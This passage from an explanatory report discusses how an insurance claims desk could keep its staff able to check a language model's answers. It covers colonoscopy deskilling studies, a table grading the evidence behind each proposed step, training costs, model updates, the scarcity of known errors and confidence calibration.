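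A later trial didn't find deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI, over 5,013 examinations. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For the less experienced doctors, the rate went from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was not a significant change once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

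The two studies may not contradict each other. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and AI mainly helps with small, subtle growths, according to *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), which comes from the team behind another long-term study that found no deskilling. If doctors had stopped looking as hard for those growths, the Norwegian figures might not show it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results among trainees who had learned with AI, but it studied only six doctors.

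The evidence that AI erodes skill is therefore weak, but a modest precaution would take little time. Each claims handler could decide one claim a day without the model, and the desk could compare the results with a baseline from before it adopted the model. It should pool the results across the team, because the Polish study used 1,443 examinations to detect a fall of six percentage points, and no single handler would make that many unaided decisions in a year.

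### How well supported each step is

| Step | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Measure locally, by task | Published tests show large differences between tasks | Evidence |
| Convert stated confidence | Arithmetic, if new cases resemble the old ones | Sound under that condition |
| Checking rule | Arithmetic with estimated costs | Sound method, invented figures |
| Written limits | Practice in aviation and nuclear power | Proposal for language models |
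| Planted errors | Becker and colleagues; airport practice | Evidence from simpler tasks |
| Separate scores for misses and needless rejections | Hofer and Schwaninger | Evidence from X-ray screening |
| Pass marks and length of course | Calculation and judgement | Proposal |
| Measure again after an update | *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* | Evidence from experiments on simpler tasks |
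| Unaided practice | Conflicting colonoscopy studies | Precautionary proposal |

### Cost, turnover and too few errors

Measuring the model may take the desk no extra time overall. Checking 200 live answers takes 2,000 minutes, but it also catches 59 errors, which saves 3,540 minutes. Checking closed claims saves no time, but it gives the desk a reusable answer key.

The operator's time is harder to recover. Suppose the course takes four hours and the test seven, 11 hours in total. Under the rule that skips household answers marked 95%, 55 of the 59 errors are in answers that she checks. If she misses a fifth of those 55, that wastes 660 minutes per 200 answers. If training halved that loss, it would recover the 11 hours after 400 answers. That takes less than three weeks at thirty answers a day, but about a year and a half at five a week, by which time the supplier may well have changed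 the model. The halving is an assumption, and a smaller effect would take longer to save the same time. An office with few claims should skip the qualification and check every answer.

Frequent model updates are mainly a problem for the operator test, because the desk can quickly remeasure the model with its answer key. If every update changed the list of limits, operators would never finish requalifying. The desk would then do better to check all of the model's output until its limits stopped changing so often, even though it would lose most of the time the model was supposed to save.

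A shortage of known errors to test people on is the hardest of these problems to solve, and it gets worse as the model improves. At the log's overall error rate, the desk needs about 136 graded answers to find 40 wrong ones. For household answers marked 95%, it needs about 800. Insurers could pool their examples, but their policies differ, and an answer that is wrong under one company's wording may be right under another's. The desk could also write artificial errors, but they may be too easy to spot.

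### Leaving it to the developer

Developers could make much of this operator training unnecessary by training models to state their confidence accurately. One improvement by a supplier would reach every customer, while each claims desk has to train its own staff. Rewarding models for accurate confidence has worked well in experiments, and an on-screen display helped doctors who already had AI training.

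But the gains from that training were much smaller on unfamiliar questions, and a developer can't know how many old commercial policies a particular insurer has. The claims desk would still have to test whether the better-calibrated model was right about 95% of the time when it stated 95% confidence on the desk's own claims. If it was, the desk could drop the conversion table, but it would still need a checking rule because the supplier doesn't know what a mistake costs the insurer.

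The desk's own software can look up the kind of policy, replace the stated 95% with the measured figure and mark the answer "check" or "send", so the desk doesn't have to wait for the supplier to improve the display. This is probably better than teaching people to convert percentages, since the trivia players rarely cited confidence figures when they changed their answers. The course could then focus on teaching people to read a policy and find the clause that the model got wrong, which the software can't do.
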